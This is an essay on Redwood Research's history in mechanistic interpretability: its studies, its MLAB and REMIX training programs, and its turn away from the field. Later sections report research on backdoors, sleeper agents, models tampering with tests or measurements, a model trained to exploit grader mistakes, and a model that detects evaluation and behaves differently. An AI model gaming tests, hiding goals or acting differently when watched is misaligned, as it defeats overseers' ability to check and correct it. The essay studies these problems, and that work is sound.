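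The number of possible terms grows very quickly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion ordered triples. Standard transformers also use functions such as exponentials, which have no exact expansion into a finite number of terms. The method worked better on specially built polynomial language models. A polynomial uses only addition and multiplication, so a researcher can expand it exactly, just as (*a* + *b*)² becomes *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*². The higher-order terms still took a great deal of computation.

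Greenblatt plotted the second- and third-order terms and read a huge amount of web text to work out what caused them. He found many small heuristics. He recalls, for instance, that a model might pay more attention to a word if it was capitalized, while another effect subtracted part of the result. First-order terms added up the evidence from individual words, higher-order terms corrected the total, and the MLPs did further calculations with no obvious pattern. He saw no short way to write all this down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. This added to Redwood's doubts about interpretability.

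### Cumulants

Greenblatt also led Redwood's work on cumulants, a tool from statistics for separating what several quantities do together from what each does alone. Redwood later published some related mathematics, with no experiments on language models. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, begin with the average of a product:

average of *XY* = (average of *X*) × (average of *Y*) + covariance of *X* and *Y*

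Let *X* be 1 if a passage contains "last" and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* do the same for "year". Suppose each word appears in half of all passages and they always appear together. The average of *XY* is then ½. The product of their separate averages is ¼, and the covariance supplies the other ¼. Splitting up the average of a product this way takes five terms for three quantities, 15 for four and 52 for five. The hope was that most of the terms would be close to zero, leaving a short explanation.

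The Wick decomposition does the same for a single case instead of an average. If a passage contains both words, *XY* is 1, which breaks down into ½ for the average, ¼ for the presence of "last", ¼ for the presence of "year", and 0 for the pair.

MacLeod and colleagues extended both decompositions from products to any function, such as a network's output. With two inputs, the joint term is the average output when both come from the same text, minus the average when each comes from a separate random text. Causal scrubbing makes the same kind of swap, so a researcher could use this term to measure how much it matters that two paths through a network receive the same text.

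Greenblatt now thinks he spent too long on software for these methods and that the methods were the wrong approach. He is also unsure whether his "is" and "was" study divided the models at the right level, so some of the mess may have come from how he divided them. Shlegeris doubts that a much better level exists. Biologists can treat a protein as a unit because its parts are attached to each other and interact far more with each other than with anything else in the cell. Shlegeris thinks transformers probably have no such unit above the level of the arithmetic.

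Nanda suggested a more hopeful explanation in the 2023 debate, that models might look messy partly because of superposition. If so, better tools for separating features would make them clearer. The skeptics replied that the position was coherent but needed its own argument, since results up to then couldn't support it.

Some of the complexity probably also comes from English itself. Almost any hint about time is relevant to choosing between "is" and "was", so even an ideal predictor would need a long list of rules. The study may therefore overstate how complicated a typical behavior is, just as the name task probably understates it.

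### The streetlight objection

Shlegeris called the usual approach "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that's where the light is. He suspected that models get most of their performance from many correlations, and that the name task was less typical of them than "is" versus "was". He still thought streetlight research was worth doing, and raised the objection in a post where he was recruiting people to do more of it.

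Greenblatt later pointed out that researchers can make the same mistake after they have chosen a behavior. They may divide a model in a way that highlights the parts they understand, then not check how much of the behavior those parts explain. An experiment can correctly show that a mechanism contributes to a behavior even if many smaller mechanisms produce most of that behavior.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows progress since then, but also that this objection still applies. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B makes a verb agree with its subject, for example by choosing "are" after "The parents". About 200 MLP neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference. Llama-3.1-8B is much larger than Greenblatt's model, and the result counts against the idea that useful explanations must always involve a huge number of neurons. But agreement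 follows a simple rule, and the sentences came from four templates. The best method also needed about 100,000 connections, far more than the number of neurons, to get above 80% of the original performance.

The same researchers asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer as their labels suggested. This is good evidence about those groups, but it leaves most of the 257 unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups the parts of a circuit by what activates them and how they affect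 the output.

### How much of a whole model current methods explain

Studies of single behaviors can't show how much of a model remains unexplained, and the percentage of performance that an explanation captures can be misleading. In the 2023 debate, the skeptics pointed out that GPT-2 small gets most of the way from a crude baseline to GPT-4's performance. By their rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Whatever made GPT-4 more capable, and possibly more dangerous, could be in the missing 2%. Nanda was unconvinced that explanations needed to be so complete, partly because he too expected models to be a big stack of boring heuristics. The skeptics preferred to measure an explanation by how much training a model would need to match its performance.

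Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report this measure for a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about the size of the one Greenblatt studied. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, trained so that the model would need only a few at a time and would still work with any combination of the others removed. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and needed an average of 205 for each token.

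When the researchers kept only the pieces that their method marked as needed, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how they set the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after only 8% to 12% of its training. When they removed random amounts of the other pieces instead of all of them, the loss matched the original model's at 27% of its training. When they searched long enough for the most damaging removals, they found some that made the model's predictions collapse, so some of the supposedly unneeded pieces still mattered in combination.

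This is much more structure than Greenblatt had found, and some of it concerns the same verbs. Two of the pieces together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". But detecting a verb already in the text is a different task from predicting the next one. The percentages also measure only how well the pieces reproduce the model. Someone would still have to explain what thousands of pieces do.

Greenblatt cautioned that his results might not fully carry over to larger models, though he thought that larger models mostly aren't easier to explain. There is some evidence that larger models are more orderly. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one earlier result on completeness to compare with their own.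 Researchers had replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder, and the resulting model performed only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

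## The training programs: MLAB and REMIX

Redwood also ran two training programs for people outside its staff. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) taught general machine learning skills and some interpretability. The Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX) covered only interpretability, and Redwood expected its participants to produce new research. At least two papers credit REMIX, and ARENA, a course that still runs, grew partly out of MLAB. The number of careers either program changed is much less clear.

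### MLAB

The first bootcamp took place in Berkeley in January 2022 with 28 participants, as Redwood Research reported a few months later. Lightcone, the group behind the forum LessWrong, helped organize it. On his podcast with Greenblatt, recorded more than three years afterward, Shlegeris remembered it as having about 40 people and taking place in December 2021. Redwood's earlier report is more reliable. Redwood planned 40 places for the second bootcamp, so he may have mixed up the two.

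Shlegeris modeled MLAB on App Academy, a coding bootcamp he attended at 19. The students there lived and programmed together, and they could keep working for hours because someone nearby could usually help when they got stuck. At MLAB, participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and had daily lectures and readings.

Participants built standard tools from scratch. In the first week they wrote every layer of ResNet, an image recognition network, and loaded the weights of a trained copy into it. They also wrote a simple version of part of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, concentrating on how it calculates the effect of each weight on the loss. In the second week they built two transformers, BERT and GPT-2, and tried interpretability techniques on GPT-2. The third week covered ways to split a model across many processors, reinforcement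 learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and more interpretability. A fourth week of individual projects was optional.

In a survey at the end, many participants said the course was more useful than they had expected. Some were surprised that it contained so little about AI alignment. Shlegeris had left alignment out on purpose because he thought alignment research on machine learning systems needed basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general.

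The second bootcamp was to start on 15 August 2022. Redwood wanted strong programmers with about a year of university mathematics, and it paid for their travel, housing and food. It also planned more systematic teaching on transformer interpretability, since its staff had spent the months since the first bootcamp doing that research. Redwood later reported that participants rated their likelihood of recommending future bootcamps at 9.2 out of 10 on average. Neel Nanda, who took part that summer, was very impressed by the quality but said he would have gained much more from it a year or two earlier.

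### The plan for REMIX

In October 2022, Redwood began recruiting 30 to 50 people to spend at least a month in Berkeley, mostly in December and January. It offered to pay for their time, travel and housing. Applicants didn't need experience in interpretability, and Redwood was particularly interested in people who had done experimental or other data-based research in any field, such as biology or economics.

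The first week of REMIX was to be a course like MLAB, built around Redwood's own studies. Participants would learn Redwood's software on Monday, find induction heads in a small model on Tuesday, and apply causal scrubbing to them on Wednesday. They would then repeat some of the work on the parenthesis model on Thursday and on the name circuit on Friday. After that, they would split into small groups, usually directed by Redwood staff, and try to explain new behaviors, probably in GPT-2 small.

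Redwood had thought a large group would produce unreliable research, but it was counting on causal scrubbing to prevent this. Participants could explore a model however they liked, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for any serious result they submitted for internal review.

The plan also depended on Redwood's own software, a library called rust-circuit. It represents a network as a computational graph that researchers can change. For instance, they can read the output of a single attention head or treat two heads in successive layers as one. Redwood said the library allowed experiments that would be painful and error-prone with other tools. But building the library took a lot of effort, and participants had to learn it before they could start their research.

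Redwood hoped to find out whether its discoveries about the name circuit applied to other tasks and models. It also thought that studying each new behavior might reveal something surprising, like the finding that GPT-2 small passes along the location of a name. Beyond the research results, Redwood wanted to find possible hires among the participants and to practice running a large joint project in case alignment research needed one later.

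Shlegeris published his doubts in the recruiting post. He estimated that the research would be worth the program's cost in money and probably the organizers' time. He didn't fully trust this estimate, because it was unusual for a large group to make progress together in this way, so the decision to go ahead also rested on the value of training people and gaining experience. He had found each new example of this kind of research useful so far, but thought it quite possible that each new one would become less useful after about ten more, a number that thirty to fifty people working in small groups could produce in one winter.

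### What came out of REMIX

REMIX ran in the winter of 2022–23, but the number of participants is uncertain. Redwood Research's page on the program gives no number. The anonymous critics wrote in March 2023 that Redwood had brought in 30 to 50 junior people, but that may not be a separate count, since the plan gave the same range.

The critics complained about poor mentorship and also questioned the timing. They said Redwood didn't intend to continue this line of research for more than another six months, so they doubted that expanding it had been justified. A former participant in Redwood's programs told them that spending seemed excessive, with unused servers costing more than $10,000. Shlegeris himself became less confident in the approach during a break in REMIX, before most participants were due to arrive.

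In the paper that introduced ACDC, an automatic circuit search, Conmy and colleagues wrote that the work would not have been possible without Redwood's support through REMIX. They also thanked Oliver Hayman, who had worked on an earlier prototype during the program.

The other is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien (2023), which studies how GPT-2 small compares years. Hanna and Liu did their work as part of REMIX, and Variengien supervised it as an intern. They wrote that REMIX had provided many of the ideas, techniques and collaborations behind the paper. Redwood continued to support them with computing and travel after the program ended.

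Conmy and Variengien had both worked on the name circuit, so each of these papers had an author who already knew the methods well. That fits the critics' complaint about mentorship, although two successful projects can't show why others failed.

### How GPT-2 small compares years

A typical prompt in the study is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 reads "1732" as two tokens, "17" and "32", so a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 such sentences with different nouns and years, and scored the model's predictions as follows:

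probability difference = total probability of later years − total probability of the start year and earlier ones

The score is 100% if the model puts all its probability on later years, and −100% if it puts it all on years that are too early. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers used path patching with a second set of sentences in which the start year always ended in 01. Nearly every two-digit year is later than 01, so a component that received "1701" instead of "1732" would support many years too early for the original sentence. If the component mattered, the score would drop.

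The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLPs, numbered 8 to 11. The heads attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs use it to make later years more probable. Some of the heads also appear in Redwood's other studies. Heads 8.8 and 9.1 recovered most of the model's performance on number ranges such as "40-", and 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the name circuit.

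The MLPs are the more interesting part, because earlier work on the name circuit had not analyzed them. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 do most of the comparing. MLP 8 acts mainly through these later MLPs. Replacing its direct contribution to the answer lowered performance by 14%, while replacing its contribution through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%.

Hanna and colleagues then looked inside MLP 10 and found that most of its 3,072 neurons made almost no difference. No single neuron could do the comparison, because each one makes some years more likely and others less likely in a fixed pattern, and the start year changes only how strongly the pattern applies. In a simplified case, one neuron might raise every year above 40 and another every year above 70. A model could then activate the first for a war that began in 1740 and the second for one that began in 1770. In GPT-2 the patterns are less tidy,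 but the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of "greater than".

To test the whole circuit, the researchers gave the real sentence only to the paths in it and the "01" sentence to everything else. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they did the reverse, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model now gave more probability to years that were too early. This is good evidence that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, though the version they tested starts at the attention heads and doesn't cover whatever earlier layers do to prepare the heads' inputs. The year circuit also failed the same strict statistical tests as the name circuit.

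How the MLPs use the start year is also unclear. Removing the dimensions that showed the activations reaching them in order of year changed the model's performance very little, even though that order looks like an obvious basis for a comparison. A more thorough method, which removed all the start-year information that a linear formula could read from the heads' output, lowered the score only to 64.7%.

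The same circuit works on some other prompts. It kept 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences saying that something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of rising years it kept only 67.8%, but adding one more MLP and two heads raised that to 90.3%.

GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and leaves the start year to be filled in, the model uses the same mechanism to predict a later year, though the correct answer must be earlier. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model doesn't use it and repeats "32". The researchers concluded that GPT-2 does something between memorizing answers and understanding numbers in general. These mistakes are useful because they show that a researcher can trace an error to a specific mechanism, at least for a behavior this simple.

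### What ARENA took from MLAB

MLAB's teaching outlasted the bootcamp. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a machine learning course, held its second run in London from 22 May to 30 June 2023. In their report on that run, O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that they had based the curriculum on MLAB, on a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and on feedback from the first ARENA, which had also drawn on MLAB and Hilton's curriculum.

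They named one specific similarity to MLAB, the heavy use of exercises, so that participants would learn to apply each skill as well as read about it. ARENA's participants also programmed in pairs. The two programs covered much the same topics: the basics of neural networks, transformers, reinforcement learning and training at scale, followed by a project. Some of the overlap in topics may come from Hilton's curriculum.

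ARENA took less from Redwood's interpretability research. Much of its interpretability material came from Nanda's open-source teaching. Participants learned to use TransformerLens, a library Nanda created, whereas REMIX had taught rust-circuit. Interpretability was the most popular part of the course, with a median rating of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. But O'Rourke and McDougall thought it took up too much of the course, and planned to add more on other approaches to alignment.

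ARENA also made its material much easier to get than MLAB's. In 2022 the MLAB curriculum wasn't public, although a reader of Redwood's announcement wanted to run an unofficial version in Finland. By the time of the 2023 report, ARENA's online group had more than 300 members, and ML4Good, another training program, had asked to use parts of the course. By 2026, ARENA had run eight times and scheduled a ninth course for October and November.

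### The evidence on careers

The first MLAB worked well as a way to recruit. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from it, and offered a job to a fourth participant, who chose a different kind of work. About two-thirds of the attendees were students who couldn't take a job immediately, which left roughly nine who could. Greenblatt also came to Redwood through MLAB, after agreeing to write course material and teach.

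Shlegeris thinks that many of the people who took MLAB, perhaps most, now work on AI safety. But he says a lot of them would have done so anyway, which is unsurprising because Redwood's selection process strongly favored people who already wanted to work on alignment or other effective altruist causes. He estimates that about 70% of the motivation for MLAB was to help people who were already interested get jobs and do them better.

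Shlegeris gives one clear example of someone who may have changed direction. A young trader at a well-known firm told the organizers he was very unlikely to leave his highly paid job for AI safety. When the two met again years later, the trader was doing safety work at an AI company. The bootcamp may not have been the cause, since the field grew enormously in the meantime.

Other organizations also benefited, as the hires at ARC Evals show. But the count of those hires included people who had only applied to work at Redwood, so it doesn't isolate the effect of MLAB or REMIX.

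ARENA's survey has a similar weakness. All 16 respondents agreed, 14 of them strongly, that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job. Most said they couldn't have learned the material on transformers and interpretability without the course. But O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged that participants could have found other programs or studied online, which made ARENA's effect difficult to measure. They planned to contact participants again after about six months, which would show where participants were working but not where they would have been working without ARENA.

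A better test would compare people who narrowly got into a program with people who narrowly missed out. MLAB was well suited to this because the first bootcamp had many more applicants than places, and Redwood scored applicants with tests and interviews. If both groups entered AI safety at the same rate, the bootcamp probably had little effect on who entered the field, though it could still have improved the work of those who did.

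## Why Redwood stopped, and whether later evidence bears it out

Redwood's leaders lost confidence in mechanistic interpretability around the end of 2022, and by the first half of 2023 they were moving the laboratory out of it. They had four reasons: explanations scored poorly when tested, models seemed to rely on a huge number of small rules of thumb, an easier method seemed available for each safety use, and the work didn't suit Redwood. Later evidence best supports the claim about easier methods. Researchers have since found more structure inside models than Redwood did, but they are still far from completely explaining any language model, and the most practical uses so far don't require a complete explanation.

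### When Redwood changed its mind

In October 2022 Redwood was still publicly committed to interpretability, and in its recruiting text for REMIX it called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. Shlegeris added that he had doubts about studying only easy behaviors, but he thought even that research looked pretty good.

By the end of March 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood had written that it was moving away from circuits. Redwood's path patching paper came out a few weeks later, so its publication dates are a poor guide to what its leaders believed. In January 2024, Shlegeris wrote that poor results from causal scrubbing had led Redwood to abandon interpretability within a few months, and that he wished it had never worked on the subject.

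Shlegeris and Greenblatt give the fullest account in a podcast they released in January 2026, about five months after recording it. Shlegeris remembers a week in December 2022, during a break in REMIX, when he was alone in the classroom where he had been giving talks, walking around and asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability really made sense. He became more skeptical as he thought it through. Greenblatt remembers that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX. If he is right, their private views had changed faster than a reader would guess from the recruiting text.

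They were looking back after Redwood had done well with other research, which makes it easy to see interpretability as a detour. Their memory for dates is also imperfect, as their account of the first bootcamp shows. But documents from 2023 confirm the timing, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt made most of the same arguments in their written debate with Neel Nanda that December. Their account rests on memory alone mainly for how much each reason counted at the time.

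### What the low scores meant

Shlegeris says the causal scrubbing scores shook the team, which had believed its explanations were good. Greenblatt partly blames the research literature for giving him the impression that people understood models better than they did, though he concedes Redwood may not have read it carefully enough.

In the 2023 debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, people read the same numbers very differently. One skeptic claimed that induction heads don't exist, if the term means heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. By one skeptic's preferred measure, the hypothesis might be less than 1% of a full explanation. Replacing a head with code that does strict induction might recover 10% to 20% of the loss. Redwood's published tests on a two-layer model had scored somewhat better, at roughly 30%.

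Nanda thought 1% was far too low, but he didn't claim that these heads do only induction. He argued that if models were an incomprehensible mess, researchers wouldn't find some heads that clearly continue repeated patterns and others that seem to have nothing to do with it. His best example of a well-explained component was head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, where copy suppression accounted for 77% of its effect. A more specific version of the explanation accounted for only 30% to 40%. The skeptics asked why numbers like these should be treated as a sign of progress.

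The two sides also disagreed about what causes a low score. Nanda thought some of the lost performance comes from the test itself. For example, one head may normally cancel part of another's output, so replacing either one disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the explanation. The skeptics saw no reason to think the errors came from anything but a wrong explanation. Later tests of the name circuit partly support Nanda, since its score depended heavily on how researchers did the ablation. Both low and high scores are therefore weaker evidence about whether an explanation is right.

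Much of the debate was about the skeptics' demand that an explanation be about 99% complete. Nanda replied that a more capable model probably gets a few crucial things right that the weaker model gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, so researchers could study those things directly. The skeptics suggested testing this by taking a task that small models can't do, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and looking for a small circuit that keeps 80% of the large model's advantage. They expected the attempt to fail, and Nanda wasn't very optimistic either.

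Nobody has clearly passed that test. The closest result in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues is for hard science questions. Circuits matched an 8-billion-parameter model less well on those questions than on picking names. A circuit is also only a list of parts, and both sides agreed that an explanation must include what the parts do.

The best evidence since then on whole models comes from Bushnaq and colleagues in 2026. Their pared-down version of a small language model performed no better than the original had after about a quarter of its training. This is progress, but it falls far short of the skeptics' standard.

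### Whether models are a mess inside

Shlegeris mainly concluded from Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was" that what models do is complicated and hard to summarize. Greenblatt expects this on general grounds. Organisms didn't evolve to be easy to understand, and he thinks training neural networks produces parts that are even less separate than those of a living body. He doesn't think this rules out understanding a model at a higher level, since people can learn how crows make decisions without understanding the crows' neurons.

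One possible reply is that sparse autoencoders find thousands of features that people can name. But those features might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, described a test of this in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* He and two colleagues trained autoencoders on a model with 70 million parameters, then on the same model with its weights replaced by random numbers. The random network still received real text, so if the text alone produced good features, they should have appeared there too. Most of the random network's features had no obvious meaning, and the best ones just responded to particular words.

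Adam Jermyn replied that Anthropic had run a similar experiment and had also found the random network's features much less interpretable. Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic's automatic scoring had rated the random and trained networks' features about equally, perhaps because a feature that responds to one word is very easy to describe. With some correction for this, the trained network's features scored higher.

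So training does create structure that researchers can find. But Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said in the same discussion that researchers still don't reach 99% with a small explanation, even for one piece of behavior. The 2026 study of subject–verb agreement had the same problem, because its explanation needed fairly few neurons but a huge number of connections. Useful explanations can be smaller than Greenblatt's study suggested, but no later work has shown that a nearly complete one can be short.

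### Whether safety needs a detailed explanation

In late 2022, Redwood's leaders listed problems that people couldn't solve without access to a model's internals. For most of these problems, the best first project didn't involve explaining the model in terms a person could understand.

In the 2023 debate, for example, the moderator, Oliver Habryka, suggested asking a model an innocent question and checking whether neurons associated with murder or deception became active. One of the skeptics answered that it would be more effective to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. A researcher collects examples of deceptive and honest text, and the probe learns which combination of activations separates them. This doesn't require understanding how the model computes those activations or what it does with them. Another participant agreed that a probe was the obvious first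 thing to try, but would have trusted a sparse autoencoder's feature somewhat more if one could be found.

Redwood originally hoped to tell a helpful model from one that was deceiving its makers. The skeptics now doubted that even very good interpretability could do this. If researchers explained only part of a model, the deception could be in the rest. If they translated all of it into a huge program with understandable variables, the parts might still interact in ways that nobody foresaw. One skeptic therefore didn't expect such evidence to lower the odds of deception by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction in the odds would lower a 20% chance of deception to about 2.4%.

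Finding strong evidence that a model *is* deceptive could be much easier. Researchers who understood its internals might find an input that makes it try to take over. The skeptics said that interpretability would have to compete with simpler methods here too.

It would also be hard to find out in advance whether the tools worked. Someone would have to build deceptive models for researchers to practice on. If the builders could use only a simple kind of training, the deception might be much easier to find than deception that arises by itself. But if they could use any method, they could design the model to defeat the tools, which might then fail even though they would have caught a natural case.

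*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) went further than Redwood, criticizing the proposed uses of interpretability in general. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed with this way of judging new science, arguing that big breakthroughs make things possible that are very hard to imagine beforehand. One of the skeptics in the December debate had been planning to write something similar, but he thought Charbel-Raphaël's post gave too little credit to speculative research and wrongly extended the case against reverse engineering to every use of a model's internals.

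Nanda similarly thought that research could be worthwhile without a detailed plan for how it would prevent a disaster. The skeptics accepted that, but wanted either a clear argument that the work would eventually be useful or a task on which to measure its usefulness. They thought mechanistic interpretability often had neither.

### Backdoors and a missing diamond

In early 2023, Redwood tried to follow its own advice by looking for problems where access to a model's internals should give an advantage. One was detecting backdoors while the model is running. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Redwood began with complicated methods, some based on ideas from causal scrubbing, and then found that simple baselines did better. Greenblatt says the team took too long to find this out.

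The other main project was about measurement tampering. Developers often judge an AI system by measurements that the system might be able to interfere with. For instance, a coding model rewarded for passing tests could change the tests so that they always pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets for testing whether a model's own knowledge could be used to detect tampering.

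The easiest to follow consists of short Python programs about a vault containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" change the contents or the code of the vault. Three measurements then check how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one program, the protector rewrites the vault's code so that it always passes the shininess and printing checks. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is safe.

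Roger and colleagues started with a model that could predict the measurements accurately and wanted to turn it into a detector for the diamond itself. They had 5,000 simple programs for training on which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 harder ones on which the measurements might be wrong.

| Harder programs | Share | Is the diamond there? | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 40% | Yes | All say yes |
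| Fake positives | 10% | No | All say yes |
| Clear negatives | 35% | No | All say no |
| Mixed cases | 15% | Almost always no | They disagree |

The detector had to separate the first two rows without labels showing which programs belonged in which. The researchers measured how often it scored a real positive higher than a fake one, so guessing would give 50%.

The method that did best on most of the datasets used the mixed cases, where the measurements disagree and something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these cases from the simple, trustworthy programs, hoping it would also recognize tampering that had corrupted every measurement. This often worked, but on one dataset the probe did worse than the simplest baselines, and on most datasets it fell well short of a probe trained with the true answers.

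The probe uses the model's internals without explaining how the model keeps track of the diamond. Greenblatt says simple methods did better than he expected, but the project was slow because the models were weak and the team had trouble finding settings it liked. Shlegeris thinks the general direction was right but regrets how strange and abstract the problems were. Redwood concentrated on problems that should be impossible to solve without access to internals, when it could have looked for ordinary ones where internals might help.

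### Simple probes and the change at Google DeepMind

Probes soon did well on a problem closer to Redwood's original one. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then do something harmful. It later trained simple linear probes to recognize prompts that would set off the harmful behavior, using a few generic examples and no special knowledge of how the sleeper agents worked. This is the sort of easier method the skeptics had in mind. But their objection about practice models also applies, because Anthropic put the behavior there deliberately, and deception that develops by itself may look different inside the model.

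Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, made a more direct comparison in 2025. It tested how well sparse autoencoders and probes could recognize users who wanted help with something harmful. An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. Classifiers limited to a few autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those prompts. Using an autoencoder trained on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then put less of its effort into sparse autoencoders.

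For tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for, this strongly supports Redwood's argument. But a probe needs labeled examples, so someone must first think of the concept. An autoencoder needs no labels and could reveal something nobody had thought to check for, though the comparison didn't test that use.

Nanda's view had changed by then. He had once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models, and saw a small chance of an enormous payoff. By mid-2025 he described interpretability as one useful tool among many, and had published an essay arguing that it won't reliably find deceptive AI. He already doubted parts of the ambitious plan in 2023, when he said ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would probably require something like 99.9% coverage.

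At the end of 2025 Nanda's team announced a turn to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers would choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they could measure progress, and try simple methods first. Redwood had reached much the same conclusion in early 2023. But Nanda's team still regards studying a model's internals as its job, while Shlegeris thinks Redwood should have done something else altogether.

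Anthropic's researchers didn't give up on detailed explanations in the same way. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review that some of them co-wrote, says that researchers must solve many open problems before the field can deliver many of its practical benefits.

### Audits of hidden goals

The best case that interpretability is useful comes from audits, in which researchers search a model for hidden problems. Marks, who later joined Anthropic, argued in 2024 that even a poor understanding of a model might already be enough for some safety uses, which would mean the 99% standard was the wrong one.

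In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal: to do whatever it believed its grader would reward, including exploiting the grader's mistakes. Four teams who didn't know about the goal tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behavior, and searches through its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success doesn't show how much the internals contributed.

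On his podcast with Shlegeris, Greenblatt says the audits hadn't needed detailed explanations, because it was enough to notice that a particular feature was active. He thinks weak tools that someone could have built fairly quickly would plausibly have worked in every case up to then. A larger test in early 2026, by researchers working with Anthropic, fits his view fairly well. They built 56 models with hidden behaviors and gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the models a wide variety of prompts.

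Anthropic also uses interpretability when it assesses new models. In 2025 it looked for internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected that it was being tested, then suppressed them, and in some cases the model behaved worse. Assessments of new models in 2026 have also used interpretability. This kind of evidence is hard to get from behavior alone, since a model that detects a test may not show what it would otherwise do. But nobody knows the right answer in a real assessment, so success is much harder to measure there than in an experiment with a planted goal.

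Greenblatt worries that Anthropic's leaders will rely on interpretability more than its progress justifies. He thinks it is very unlikely to solve most safety problems in the time people at Anthropic expect to have. He says Anthropic's staff tend to be more hopeful about the field than he is, but that some of the hopeful staff don't expect it to solve most of the problem either. The audits so far are consistent with that more modest hope, since they show that partial understanding can be useful. Redwood's leaders had been less skeptical of this than of the need for reverse engineering.

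### A poor fit for Redwood

Redwood's last reason for stopping concerned its own researchers' strengths and interests. Shlegeris had chosen interpretability because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, and he now thinks this wasn't the most important skill for the work. He and Greenblatt were more interested in predicting how AI development would go and what a careless, hurried company could still do with little effort to reduce the danger. Ambitious interpretability made little use of that kind of thinking, because if it succeeded completely, a developer could just check whether a model was plotting and would have few awkward compromises left to consider.

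Later interpretability results cannot confirm or refute this argument, since another group might have been well suited to the same research. The argument also partly concerns mistakes that Redwood could have made in any field. Shlegeris thinks the team should have acted like biologists with the first microscope, doing the simplest experiments that nobody had tried and reporting what they saw. Instead, it spent much of its time developing methods that it then tested only a little. Greenblatt says he had poor instincts about which ideas to pursue first and when to give up.

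Growth made these mistakes more damaging. Redwood aimed to double its technical staff every six months, and it reached about 20 people, including interns, in 2022. Some of the people most excited about interpretability left as the leaders lost interest in it. By late 2023, Redwood had four full-time employees and was working on ways to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to.

Shlegeris also thinks that he and Greenblatt were gloomier than most people in the field. They had really wanted to predict when a model would say "is" or "was", and they were annoyed that they couldn't. Other researchers were more willing to look for something that did work. Shlegeris doesn't object to that, but he wants people to admit when they have replaced one goal with another. He now thinks interpretability may be worth doing for other reasons. Greenblatt gives the example of an old post about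 the views of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, which discussed turning whole models into understandable code, and asks whether the field has given up on that dream.

Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has since overcorrected. He worries that it now prefers projects that seem doable but would help only in complicated ways, and that it does too little risky research that would obviously matter if it worked. One idea he wants people to try is close to the work Redwood gave up. Future models may reason in long series of vectors instead of words, and he thinks researchers might be able to train a decoder to translate those vectors into English without first working out what each part of the network does.

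## Which methods and people reached the AI companies

Redwood's interpretability program had its clearest effect on Google DeepMind. Researchers there used Redwood's tests on a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023, and the company later hired Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the name circuit. OpenAI treated causal scrubbing as a standard in 2025 but ran an easier test. Anthropic's interpretability researchers know Redwood's methods but mostly use their own.

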